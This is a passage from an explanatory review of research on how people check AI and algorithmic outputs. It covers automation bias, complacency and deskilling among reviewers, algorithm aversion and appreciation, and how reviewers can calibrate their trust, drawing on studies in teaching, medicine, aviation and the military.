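Goulas and colleagues think that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence, so a strict algorithm may look rigorous and a generous one sloppy. Their evidence comes from teachers' ratings of whoever had given the original mark on five qualities, including ability and responsibility. The researchers estimated how much of the label's effect ran through each rating. For harsh marks, perceived ability accounted for 0.22 of the 0.30 points and perceived responsibility for 0.14. These add up to more than the whole effect because the estimates overlap. For lenient marks, teachers rated the algorithm lower than the colleague on all five qualities, and the researchers linked those lower ratings to stricter correction.

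The explanation has a serious problem because the reported findings on perceived ability conflict. The analysis of harsh marks implies that the algorithm label raised perceived ability, but Goulas and colleagues report that teachers rated the algorithm's ability below the colleague's for both harsh and lenient marks. The gap was smaller for harsh marks. If teachers did rate the algorithm lower, the label can't have increased deference by making the marker seem more able than a colleague. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their own mark, so some may have rated the marker highly to justify their decision. The experiment gives good evidence that the label affected how teachers corrected harsh marks, but it doesn't establish why.

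The effect of the label on harsh marks was largest among teachers who might seem best prepared to work with AI. It was 0.46 points for those younger than 51, 0.44 for those with a master's degree or doctorate, 0.49 for those who rated their technological skills highly and 0.53 for humanities teachers. It was small and not significant for teachers who were older, had only a bachelor's degree, were less confident with technology or taught science. But some of the confidence intervals overlap, including those for age, so the true differences between groups may be smaller.

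Teachers deferred to the harsh algorithmic marks even though few were enthusiastic about AI marking. Their average willingness to let AI mark work was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to 5. That they deferred anyway is another sign that stated attitudes only weakly predict reliance.

### Not looking, or not believing what one sees

Reviewers may accept errors because they stop looking for evidence, or because they find the evidence and give it too little weight. The flight simulations suggested that both happen. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick traced errors of omission to lapses in vigilance. They attributed errors of commission to people failing to take other information into account and believing that the automated aid had better judgement.

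A doctor can interpret an image correctly and still follow wrong advice from an AI. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast imaging experiment published in 2026, doctors in specialist training assigned images a BI-RADS category and decided what should happen to the patient next, sometimes after seeing a wrong AI risk estimate. When they chose the right category despite the wrong estimate, they still changed the treatment plan to fit the estimate 19.4% of the time. The reverse, a wrong category with the right plan, happened in only 4.3% of evaluations.

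These doctors described the image correctly, so they were still looking at it. They seem to have trusted their own reading of what the image showed but not their judgement about what to do next. An organisation that checked only whether they chose the right category would miss most of the harm.

*Ironies of Generative AI* quotes a designer who had no problem with a design they would never have produced themselves, because the system had made it. It also cites a study in which both expert and novice advertising writers were overconfident about the quality of AI drafts and didn't revise them thoroughly.

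Reviewers who agree quickly with an AI may still be checking its output. In a 2023 experiment, *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, people looked for faults in products with help from an AI that could highlight suspected faults. When there was no fault and the AI highlighted nothing, people agreed with it faster than with a version that had no highlighting. If they had been blindly trusting the absence of highlights, they should also have missed more of the faults that the AI missed. They didn't, so they may have become quicker at recognising a product without faults.

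### Rare errors

The more accurate a system is, the less often a check finds an error. If a proper check takes two minutes, a reviewer spends 20 minutes for every error present when one output in ten is wrong, and more than 33 hours when one in 1,000 is wrong. Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that as AI becomes more reliable, it can become harder and more expensive for employers to motivate people to oversee it. In the example above, a bonus for each error caught would have to be 100 times as large at the lower error rate to make each check equally worthwhile.

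A lower detection rate doesn't prove that attention has slipped, though. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the hurdle *a*/(1 − *a*) applies to each case as well as to a reviewer's overall record. She should override a model that is right 90% of the time only if the evidence she sees is more than nine times as likely to appear with a wrong output as with a right one. For a model that is right 99.9% of the time, it should be more than 999 times as likely. A sensible reviewer of the more accurate model will therefore accept many suspicious outputs, and some of them will be wrong. In signal detection terms, she has raised her criterion, *c*, while her sensitivity, *d*′, hasn't changed. A loss of vigilance would instead lower her sensitivity, because she would take in less of the evidence.

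Many experiments report only how often people followed wrong advice, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. The same issue arises in cancer screening. The 2024 paper *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the possibility that radiologists unconsciously change how readily they report an abnormality when AI sorts scans into lists with more cancers than usual.

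Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found more direct evidence of inattention in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. People did several simulated flight tasks at once while an automated system watched for engine faults. After about 20 minutes, they were much worse at noticing the system's failures if its reliability had stayed constant than if it had varied. When watching for failures was their only task, they noticed them well in both cases. Constant reliability therefore made people less attentive only when they had other tasks to do.

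### Workload and time pressure

Reviewers usually have other tasks to attend to. *Ironies of Generative AI* cites research in which people with a high workload had less attention left for monitoring imperfect automation and took much longer to detect its errors.

AI can create this workload itself. *HAIF* (2026), a proposed framework for teams that combine people and AI, gives the example of a 20-page report that takes seconds to generate and hours to check. Managers who plan only for the time it takes to generate the report will take on too much work, and a backlog of checking will use up the time they thought they had saved.

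Suppose a moderator reviews 400 flagged posts in an eight-hour day, spending 72 seconds on each. If the forum starts sending her 800, she has 36 seconds for each. That may be enough time to recognize an obvious insult but too little to look up the football match that explains a joke. She would then accept more wrong flags even if she trusted the classifier no more than before.

But time pressure can't be the whole explanation. The Greek teachers had one piece of work to mark and a list of what was right and wrong in it. The flight-task students missed events that other students caught by watching the same gauges.

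### Who is responsible for the error?

Reviewers may also check less because they feel that the system, its developer or a colleague will answer for mistakes. *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) found that telling professional pilots they would be accountable made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, so this doesn't show that feeling accountable caused the checking.

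The 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gives better evidence of cause and effect. Making participants accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions reduced errors of both omission and commission. Instructions may have had less effect on the pilots because they were used to being responsible for an aircraft.

iStart's *The silent threat of AI complacency*, a trade-press article, describes six more recent experiments with more than 1,300 participants, published in the *Journal of Service Management*. The researchers concluded that the root cause of people's failure to check AI outputs was a lack of accountability for monitoring them. The Greek teachers who saw the marker as more responsible also left more of the error in place, which fits the idea that people check less when someone else seems to have taken responsibility.

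### Habit and loss of skill

Reviewers can also get worse at catching errors over months of using a system. They might get into the habit of accepting its outputs, or lose the skill they need to judge them. Researchers can test for habit by making the system fail after it has worked well for a while, but they have to take the system away and see how people do on their own to test for loss of skill.

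Spatola (2026) reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that people in his experiments relied more on AI over time when it gave direct answers than when it supported their own deliberation. When the AI later gave incorrect guidance, those who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. The article, written for policymakers, gives no figures, so it doesn't show how large the effect was.

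*HAIF* cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more reliable an automatic system is, the less practice its operators get and the less able they are to step in when it fails. *HAIF* predicts that experienced staff will catch AI errors well at first but gradually get worse without anyone noticing. It reports no measurements of such a decline.

The best-known measurements come from colonoscopy, an examination in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. AI can highlight possible adenomas, growths that sometimes turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced such a system in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.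 The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before they started using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they started using it, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. The decline remained significant after adjusting for other factors, such as patients' age and sex. The researchers suggest that doctors who got used to the AI became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without it.

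This result is worrying, but the study was observational, and other things could have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been rushed. Even with the AI, they found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Since such systems usually increase detection, the patients or the working conditions may have changed too. Three months is also a short time for a doctor who has done thousands of examinations to lose a skill. A loss of attention seems at least as likely, and it might be easier to reverse.

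A four-week MIT study found a decline in unaided performance outside medicine. In the study, 67 people judged whether pairs of headlines and images were real (Mansoor, *Over-reliance on chatbots can diminish critical-thinking skills, study finds*). Their accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points while they had a chatbot's help, according to MIT Media Lab. But MIT Media Lab's *Your brain on AI* reports that they became 15% worse at identifying fake news on their own than they had been before, while about a quarter felt that they had improved. These people may not notice that they have become worse reviewers. However, the study compared participants with their own earlier performance, so boredom or harder items could have contributed to the decline.

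AI can also stop people from acquiring a skill. INSEAD Knowledge describes an experiment in which chess players learned less when they could ask an AI for help whenever they liked than when the system controlled how much help they got. The loss was smaller among highly motivated players, but advanced players were no better protected than beginners. Experience did help people resist wrong advice in the imaging experiments, but those readers had gained it before the AI arrived. A radiologist who trains with AI may not develop the same resistance.

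### Why the findings differ

How often reviewers accept wrong outputs varies by task. The quality-control experiment found little sign of overreliance, perhaps because its AI made so many errors that people had good reason to stay alert. The child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania, who had other records to check, often corrected scores that were too low. But in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) argue from several years of their own experiments that bad AI predictions tend to make experts perform worse across safety-critical jobs.

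Researchers also disagree about whether people defer more to machines than to other people. The Greek teachers did so only when the machine's output was harsh. Spatola writes that in his experiments on complex judgements, advice from human experts had more influence than advice from algorithms.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. This is compatible with the mammogram results, because a reviewer can give an AI's advice too little weight in general and still be misled by it in a particular case.

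Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 40% chance of having pneumonia, and she treats patients when she thinks the chance is above 50%. An AI puts the chance at 95%. If she moves 30% of the way towards the AI's figure, her estimate rises to 56.5% and she treats the patient. If the AI is wrong about this patient, she has made an error of commission that she would have avoided alone. But she should probably have moved even further towards the AI's figure if it is right about most such patients.

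## Do people distrust algorithms or prefer them?

The radiologist in that example made a mistake even though she probably gave the AI too little weight. Many researchers attribute such underuse to algorithm aversion, a tendency to give an algorithm less weight than equally good or worse human judgement. Others have found algorithm appreciation, where people give advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm than from a person. Aversion would lead reviewers to reject correct outputs, and appreciation could lead them to accept wrong ones, so an organisation that relies on reviewers needs to know which to expect.

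### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked why people so often choose a human forecaster over a better algorithm. Their algorithms were simple statistical formulas, not modern AI. Psychologists had argued since the 1950s that such formulas usually predict better than people, and a review of 136 studies found an average advantage of 10%. Dietvorst and colleagues suspected that people give up on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, and tested this in five experiments with 2,367 participants in total.

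The first experiment had three steps:

1. Participants played the part of an admissions officer at a business school. They had to predict how well real students had done, as a percentile within their class, from details such as test scores, work experience and the quality of their essays. The researchers had built a statistical model that used the same details.
2. The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice predictions and learned the true results. Another saw 15 of the model's predictions with the true results. A third made predictions and saw the model's as well. The last group skipped the practice.
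3. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students. Each prediction within five percentiles of the truth earned $1, and the choice applied to all ten.

People who had seen the model's predictions were much less likely to choose it. They also had less confidence in it, about 2.5 to 2.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 to 3.2 among people who hadn't seen its predictions. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves, although those mistakes were larger on average than the model's.

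Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better. In three of the four experiments that allowed a comparison, even these people were significantly less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform.

Pride in their own ability doesn't fully explain why people avoid a model after seeing it err. In one experiment, participants chose between the model's predictions and an earlier participant's rather than their own, and seeing the model err still made them less willing to use it. In two others, participants predicted how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. Their errors were almost twice as large as the model's, but seeing the model perform still made them less likely to choose it.

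The effect seems to have been weaker when the model had such a clear lead. A rough calculation from the published test results puts the correlation between seeing both sets of predictions and rejecting the model at 0.38 in the first experiment and 0.15 in the larger airline experiment. The experiments also differed in task and participants, so the size of the lead may not be the reason.

In the first experiment, the model's lead would have been hard to notice on the measure that determined the bonus. Its predictions would have earned participants $1.78 on average, and their own would have earned $1.38. This means the model came within five percentiles of the truth about 18% of the time and participants about 14% of the time. Over 15 practice students, the model would average about 2.7 predictions that close, and participants about 2.1.

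Participants also expected far too much of both the model and themselves. In the larger airline experiment, people who had seen no predictions thought the model would get 30 of the 50 states exactly right and that they would get 17, but the true figures were 6 and 2. It was reasonable for people to lose some confidence in the model when they saw how it did. But the bonus depended on which forecaster was better, and most people who said they were equally confident in both chose the human.

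### Letting people adjust the output

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), the same researchers looked for a way to make people more willing to use an imperfect algorithm. In the first experiment, 288 people predicted how 20 high-school students had scored on a maths test, again as percentiles. The researchers told them that a statistical model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Three groups then chose, under different rules, between using the model and relying entirely on themselves.

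| If participants chose the model, they could... | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| not change its predictions | 32% |
| change up to 10 of its 20 predictions by any amount | 73% |
| change every prediction by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |

Giving people a little control over the model's predictions more than doubled the share who used it, and their predictions were more accurate as a result. People didn't use all the freedom they had. Those who could move each prediction by up to 10 percentiles ended up 4.7 percentiles away from the model on average, and only 39% of those who could change 10 predictions changed all 10.

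A later experiment in the paper found that the size of the permitted adjustment didn't affect how many people chose the model. In another, people who could adjust the model's predictions didn't lose confidence in it after it made mistakes and were more willing to keep using it. They seem to have wanted some way to step in when they thought the model was wrong.

A reviewer who can override outputs already has this kind of control, so she may be less reluctant to use an algorithm than someone who must hand over the whole decision. The experiment also suggests that reviewers would still use the algorithm if an organisation limited how much they could change its outputs. Such a limit would suit numerical outputs, like a risk score or a sales forecast, better than yes/no decisions, where any change reverses the output.

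A fourth group saw all the model's predictions and could use them as they liked. Their answers were 8.2 percentiles from the model's on average, compared with 18.7 for people who didn't see the model's predictions. Seeing the predictions appears to have moved people more than halfway towards them, although most people in the group that couldn't change the model had refused to use it.

### The same advice under two labels

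Researchers often measure how far people move towards advice with a figure called weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a person first estimates 40, receives advice of 60 and changes her answer to 48. She has moved 8 of the 20 units towards the advice, so her weight on advice is 8/20, or 0.4. The weight would be 0 if she ignored the advice and 1 if she adopted it. It is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, because the formula then divides by zero.

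*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) used this measure to compare responses to identical advice under two labels. The advice was the average of earlier participants' answers. Because averaging is a simple algorithm, the researchers could truthfully attribute the advice to either people or an algorithm.

| Task | Participants | Weight on advice from "people" | Weight on advice from an "algorithm" |
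|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a man's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Predict a song's place in the charts | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predict how attractive and entertaining someone would find a possible date | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

All three differences were statistically significant. In the first task, a participant who initially guessed 143 pounds and received advice of 163 would have moved to 149 with average reliance on advice from people, and to 152 with average reliance on advice from an algorithm. The man weighed 164 pounds, so following the advice more closely made the estimates more accurate.

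Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the dating experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to give human advice 14 percentage points more weight than algorithmic advice. People actually gave the algorithmic advice more weight, by almost as large a margin.

Even people who prefer algorithms to other people may use them too little. In a further experiment with 671 participants, some received a guess from one randomly chosen person and others an algorithm's average of 314 people's guesses. The best weight for one other person's guess is about 0.5, because the average of two guesses is usually more accurate than either. Logg and colleagues put the best weight for the algorithm's average at 1, because an average of 314 guesses is so much better than one person's. Participants gave the algorithm's average more weight than the single guess (0.34 compared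 with 0.24), but this was further below the best weight.

### How both findings can hold

The two sets of experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. Participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments never saw how well the algorithm had performed. In the earlier work by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who hadn't seen the model perform either preferred it or had no clear preference. Those who had seen it err were less likely to choose it, and because participants were randomly assigned, seeing the errors was probably the cause.

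People don't always lose faith in an algorithm after seeing it err. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which people still preferred a computer's advice on logic problems after it had made mistakes. Unlike participants in these experiments, many reviewers never learn which outputs were wrong, and some may lose faith in a good algorithm just because it disagrees with them.

People are sometimes willing to let an algorithm decide for them, so the difference between taking advice and handing over the decision doesn't fully explain why studies disagree. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing anyone the model's past performance. Participants chose whether to base their bonus entirely on the model's estimate or on their own, and 66% chose the model's. In the maths-test experiment, only 32% chose the model when they couldn't change its predictions. Those participants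 knew the model's average error, which may have put them off, but the two experiments also used different tasks and participants.

People are more willing to choose an algorithm over someone else's judgment than over their own. In the repeated airline task, 88% of people chose the model over another participant, and 66% chose it over themselves. Both groups had about the same confidence in the model, but people were more confident in their own estimate than in a stranger's. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found similar overconfidence in the fact-checking experiment described earlier.

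An easy target can also make people overconfident. In one experiment with business students, Dietvorst and colleagues paid some participants for predictions within 20 percentiles of the truth instead of 5. These participants were more confident in their own predictions, no more confident in the model's, and less likely to choose the model. So some apparent distrust of algorithms is overconfidence. Overconfidence doesn't explain all of it, because people who had seen the model err also avoided it when the alternative was a stranger's prediction.

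People's preference also depends on which human the algorithm is compared with. Logg and colleagues' first three experiments compared an algorithm with ordinary participants, while some studies that found aversion compared a computer with an expert. In a 2006 study, people who imagined being patients were more likely to follow a recommendation for an operation from a doctor than from a computer. They might reasonably have assumed that the doctor knew more. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed data from a 2019 paper that had reported a general preference for human medical providers. They found this preference only when the human and the AI had equally good records. When people knew that the AI had performed better, they clearly preferred the AI.

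### Subjective tasks

People may also think algorithms suit some tasks better than others. Most people are used to weather forecasts from computer models, but fewer are used to getting fashion advice from them. According to Logg and colleagues, earlier studies found that people relied more on friends than on recommendation software when choosing books, films and jokes.

But people aren't always averse to algorithms on subjective tasks. Participants in the dating experiment gave more weight to advice from an "algorithm", although few judgements are more subjective than whether two people will like each other. They were predicting someone else's taste, whereas a person choosing a film is trying to satisfy their own. A friend recommending a film also knows the person choosing it, while the 48 people behind the dating advice were strangers to everyone involved. People may therefore prefer a friend's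 advice because of what the friend knows rather than because of the kind of task.

This distinction could matter in jobs like content moderation. A moderator may feel that only a person can judge whether a joke is offensive, but her job is to apply the forum's guidelines, not her own taste. Her sense that the task is subjective is a good reason to override the classifier only if she can apply the guidelines or account for the context better than it can.

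### Do experts behave differently?

Most participants in these experiments had no special expertise, but many reviewers do. Logg and colleagues recruited 70 professionals in American national security and compared them with 301 people from an online platform. Everyone guessed a man's weight and estimated the chances of strong electric-car sales by Tesla, sanctions in response to a cyber attack, and the formal start of Brexit. The online participants gave more weight to advice when it came from an "algorithm". The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source.

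This looks more like confidence in their own judgement than aversion to algorithms. It may still lead to underreliance, since an override has the same effect whether the reviewer distrusts algorithms or discounts everyone's advice. Experts aren't always wrong to rely less on algorithms, though. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, false suggestions were least likely to mislead the most experienced radiologists.

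Logg and colleagues also report that, among people who received "algorithmic" advice, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the online participants'. They attribute this to the professionals' failure to use the advice. But the result rests on only three events, and the advice for one of them was badly wrong, giving a 12% chance of cyber sanctions that were later imposed.

The researchers scored forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities given to "yes" and "no". Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst. The advice scored 0.08 on Tesla, 1.55 on the sanctions and 0.42 on Brexit, for an average of 0.68. Someone who answered 50% every time would have done better, with a score of 0.5. So the experiment is good evidence that these professionals ignored advice, but we can learn little from it about how much accuracy professionals usually lose by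 doing so.

### What people say about algorithms

Attitude surveys are a poor guide to how people will use an algorithm. *In Praise of Computation* reports preliminary findings on how people choose between a human decision-maker and an algorithm across a range of settings. People split about equally when given a simple choice between the two. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not change their minds.

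People who state a preference without knowing how good the algorithm is may therefore differ in how firmly they hold it. Someone who says she would rather have a human decide may still follow an algorithm's output when she sees it, as the Greek teachers did with harsh marks from an "algorithm".

### Cadets and the public

Underreliance can be as dangerous as overreliance. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this.

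Kahn and colleagues wanted to know whether future officers use AI advice better than other people. In May 2025, they surveyed 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken part in the same experiment in 2022. They limited the public sample to people aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

Participants each identified ten aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of their wings and tails, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was right. They described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing.

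The main results come from the five easier rounds, and only from those with an AI suggestion.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| "Algorithm aversion" | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| "Automation bias" | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |

The percentages are shares of rounds, not of people, so the 45% figure does not mean that 45% of the public is averse to algorithms. It may not even mean that people rejected correct advice in 45% of the rounds.

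Kahn and colleagues count a round as algorithm aversion if the AI was right and the person did not follow it, and they define following as switching to the AI's answer. They say that they included only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But the totals are about what one would expect if they had included every easier round with an AI suggestion. Four of the nine possible conditions involved an AI, so the expected totals are:

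Public: 702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560

Cadets: 236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524

If the totals include every such round, a person who was right from the start, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as averse to the algorithm. About half the suggestions were right, so the 718 rounds would be roughly 90% of the public's rounds with a right suggestion. That high a share makes more sense if many of those people already had the right answer. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

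The automation-bias figures are also hard to interpret because the totals include rounds in which the AI was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow. Kahn and colleagues also analyzed the wrong suggestions alone, adjusting for differences such as age and accuracy in practice rounds. They estimated that the public switched to the AI's wrong answer 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%. These figures are more useful for judging overreliance, and they still show a gap between the groups.

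Neither the public nor the cadets showed any sign of algorithm aversion in the usual sense of taking an AI less seriously than a human analyst. The public switched answers in 12.1% of rounds with an AI and 11.1% with a human. The cadets switched in 6.5% and 6.1%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The cadets switched more often when the adviser had been tested extensively (8.5% of rounds) than when it was still in testing (4.6%). The public's answers barely differed between the two cases. The cadets' response is encouraging, because how well a system has been tested is a much better reason to follow it than whether it is a machine.

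The cadets also had more doubts about AI in general than the public did. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, by 6.9 percentage points, while the public agreed by a margin of 26.6 points. Yet the cadets followed the AI about as readily as they followed the human analyst.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' lower rate of automation bias, but the experiment can't establish this. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right compared with the public's 52%. The adjusted figures account for this, but not for every other difference between the groups. The public also answered three years before the cadets, when chatbots were less common than in 2025.

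### One weight for every case

An average can conceal another problem. A reviewer might give an algorithm a sensible amount of weight overall but fail to give it more weight in the cases where it deserves more. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call this naive advice weighting. They suspected that people combine their own prediction, *H*, with the algorithm's, *A*, using the same weight, *w*, every time:

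final prediction = *wA* + (1 − *w*)*H*

Always giving an algorithm's prediction the same weight is a problem when a person sometimes has private information, meaning relevant knowledge that the algorithm lacks. Suppose an algorithm predicts that a shop will sell 100 sandwiches in each of two weeks, while the manager expects 140. In the first week, she has only a hunch. In the second, she knows about a festival next door that isn't in the algorithm's data. She gives the algorithm's prediction a weight of 0.5 both times.

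| Week | Algorithm | Manager alone | Actual sales | Manager's final prediction | Best weight on the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 140 | 100 | 120 | 1 |
| Festival | 100 | 140 | 140 | 120 | 0 |

She relies too little on the algorithm in the ordinary week and too much in the festival week. A different constant weight wouldn't solve the problem, because her two errors add up to 40 whatever constant weight she chooses. With a weight of 0.8, for example, she would predict 108 both times, which would reduce her error in the ordinary week from 20 to 8 but increase it in the festival week from 20 to 32.

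Her average weight of 0.5 also equals the average of the two best weights. Her trust is therefore calibrated on average but not in individual cases, and someone who looked only at the averages would conclude that she relies on the algorithm exactly as much as she should.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the idea in an online experiment in which people predicted demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm. People showed the expected bias towards a constant weight, which increased prediction error by 20% to 61%. Similarly, in *Warnings and Endorsements*, people corrected a model about as much for familiar cases as for unfamiliar ones.

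Two remedies reduced prediction error. Telling people which features the algorithm used, but not how it used them, reduced error by 25%, presumably because people could work out what information the algorithm lacked. Getting people to stop averaging, and instead adjust the algorithm's prediction only for their private information, reduced error by 34%.

Using the second method, the sandwich manager would start from 100 each week, then add nothing for her hunch and 40 for the festival. The method works well here because the algorithm is right about ordinary weeks. If the algorithm had a fault that affected every week, she would repeat its mistakes unless she had information that revealed them.

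### When rejecting an algorithm is reasonable

In the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, the model used the same facts that participants saw, so participants had little reason to prefer their own predictions. Yet when asked to compare themselves with the model, many said that people were better at learning from mistakes and at finding promising candidates whom others overlook. That belief cost them money in the experiments, but it might be correct in a job where people learn things that never reach the algorithm.

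Suppose a bank's model gives a loan applicant a 90% chance of repaying, or odds of 9 to 1. A loan officer then hears that the applicant lost his job yesterday. If such news is 20 times as common among applicants who default as among those who repay, the odds of repayment fall to 9 to 20, or a chance of about 31%. The officer should probably reject the model's recommendation to lend, even if the model is generally right more often than she is.

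It's different if the officer objects to a factor the model already includes. Suppose the applicant has a short credit history, which is three times as common among people who default. The model has already lowered the odds of repayment from 27:1 to 9:1, or 90%, because of it. If she counts the short history again, she will lower them to 3:1, or 75%. A bank that requires an 80% chance of repayment would then reject an applicant who met its standard.

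In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) include this distinction in a mathematical model. In their analysis, whether AI helps depends mainly on two forces, one of which is how much information it adds to what the person already knows.

People don't seem to make this distinction well without help. The radiologists who underused AI predictions in the study by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues also didn't account for the overlap between those predictions and their own information, according to the working paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). If a radiologist's diagnosis of pneumonia and an AI's prediction of it are both based on the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were based on different signs.

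For the same reason, an organisation can't identify algorithm aversion just by counting overrides. The child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania had good reason to go against many low risk scores, but they might have looked averse to the algorithm to anyone who saw only the scores and the decisions.

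## Can reviewers learn how far to trust a system?

Lee and See argued in 2004 that trust should match what a system can do. Calibrated trust of this kind requires knowing when the system is likely to be wrong, as well as how often it is right overall. A hotline worker who overrides a risk score for a good reason has some idea of when the score is unreliable. A moderator who knows that nearly all of a classifier's errors involve sarcasm can accept most flags quickly and read the sarcastic posts herself.

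Even overall reliability depends on which patients are considered. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, points out that a doctor may be more reliable than a model for the whole population but less reliable for the local community, or for patients with one disease. There may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison over the others.

Researchers also have no agreed way to measure how well someone's trust is calibrated. Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, propose the reward that a team loses by following the wrong opinions:

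trust calibration distance = reward from the best possible decisions − reward actually earned

If a reviewer makes 100 decisions worth one point each and gets 80 right, the distance from a perfect score is 20. But if she and the AI had the same wrong answer in 8 of the 20 cases she got wrong, following either would have led to the same mistake. The measure therefore counts some errors as misplaced trust that better trust could not have prevented. Henrique and Santos also trained a program to recommend whether to follow the reviewer or the AI in each case. It increased rewards by 10% to 38% on data from earlier experiments, but no reviewers used its recommendations, and training it requires cases with known outcomes.

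### Learning where a system fails

People can learn where a system makes mistakes if they get enough feedback and the mistakes follow a simple pattern. In *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) define a model's error boundary as the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. A user's mental model is her idea of where that line is.

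The researchers tested this with a game set in a factory. Players saw objects on an assembly line and received advice from an AI called Marvin about whether each one was defective. They could accept the advice or press a button to get the right answer. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents, accepting bad advice lost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. If Marvin is right with probability *p*, accepting pays only when:

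4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > 80%

The researchers chose at random which objects counted as defective, so players could learn when Marvin was wrong but not how to do the inspection themselves.

On average, players got closer to the best possible score as the game went on, but learning could be slow. Marvin was wrong about small circles, but one player first learned to override Marvin only on small red ones. She then lost money on small blue circles, learned to override Marvin on those too, and made another mistake on a red one. Most of her errors came in the first 45 rounds, before she worked out that the colour didn't matter.

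Players scored higher when one combination of features, such as "red and square", explained all the errors than when two combinations did, such as "red and square, or small and circular". They generally scored lower when the objects had more features. Errors that followed a pattern only some of the time were also harder to learn.

Real reviewers probably learn less than these players did. The players got feedback after each decision, as did the people who learned to correct misleading confidence figures in the experiment described earlier. Bansal and colleagues also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to filter out people who weren't trying, which may have removed some who tried and failed to learn.

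An article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, describes a more discouraging experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard poor algorithmic recommendations even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The article includes no figures or information on whether participants found out the right answers. If they didn't, the result would be much less surprising, because they would have had little to learn from.

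### Judging a model by how often it agrees

Reviewers without feedback can still compare a model's answers with their own. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) ran three online experiments to test whether people do this. Participants read about two people who had met at a speed-dating event and predicted whether one wanted to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their own.

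The first experiment had 301 participants, who received no feedback. It began with 20 cases on which people in a pilot study had felt sure and at least 80% had given the same answer. That answer was right in 14 cases and wrong in 6. The researchers made up predictions for three models that were equally accurate but agreed with the majority answer to different degrees.

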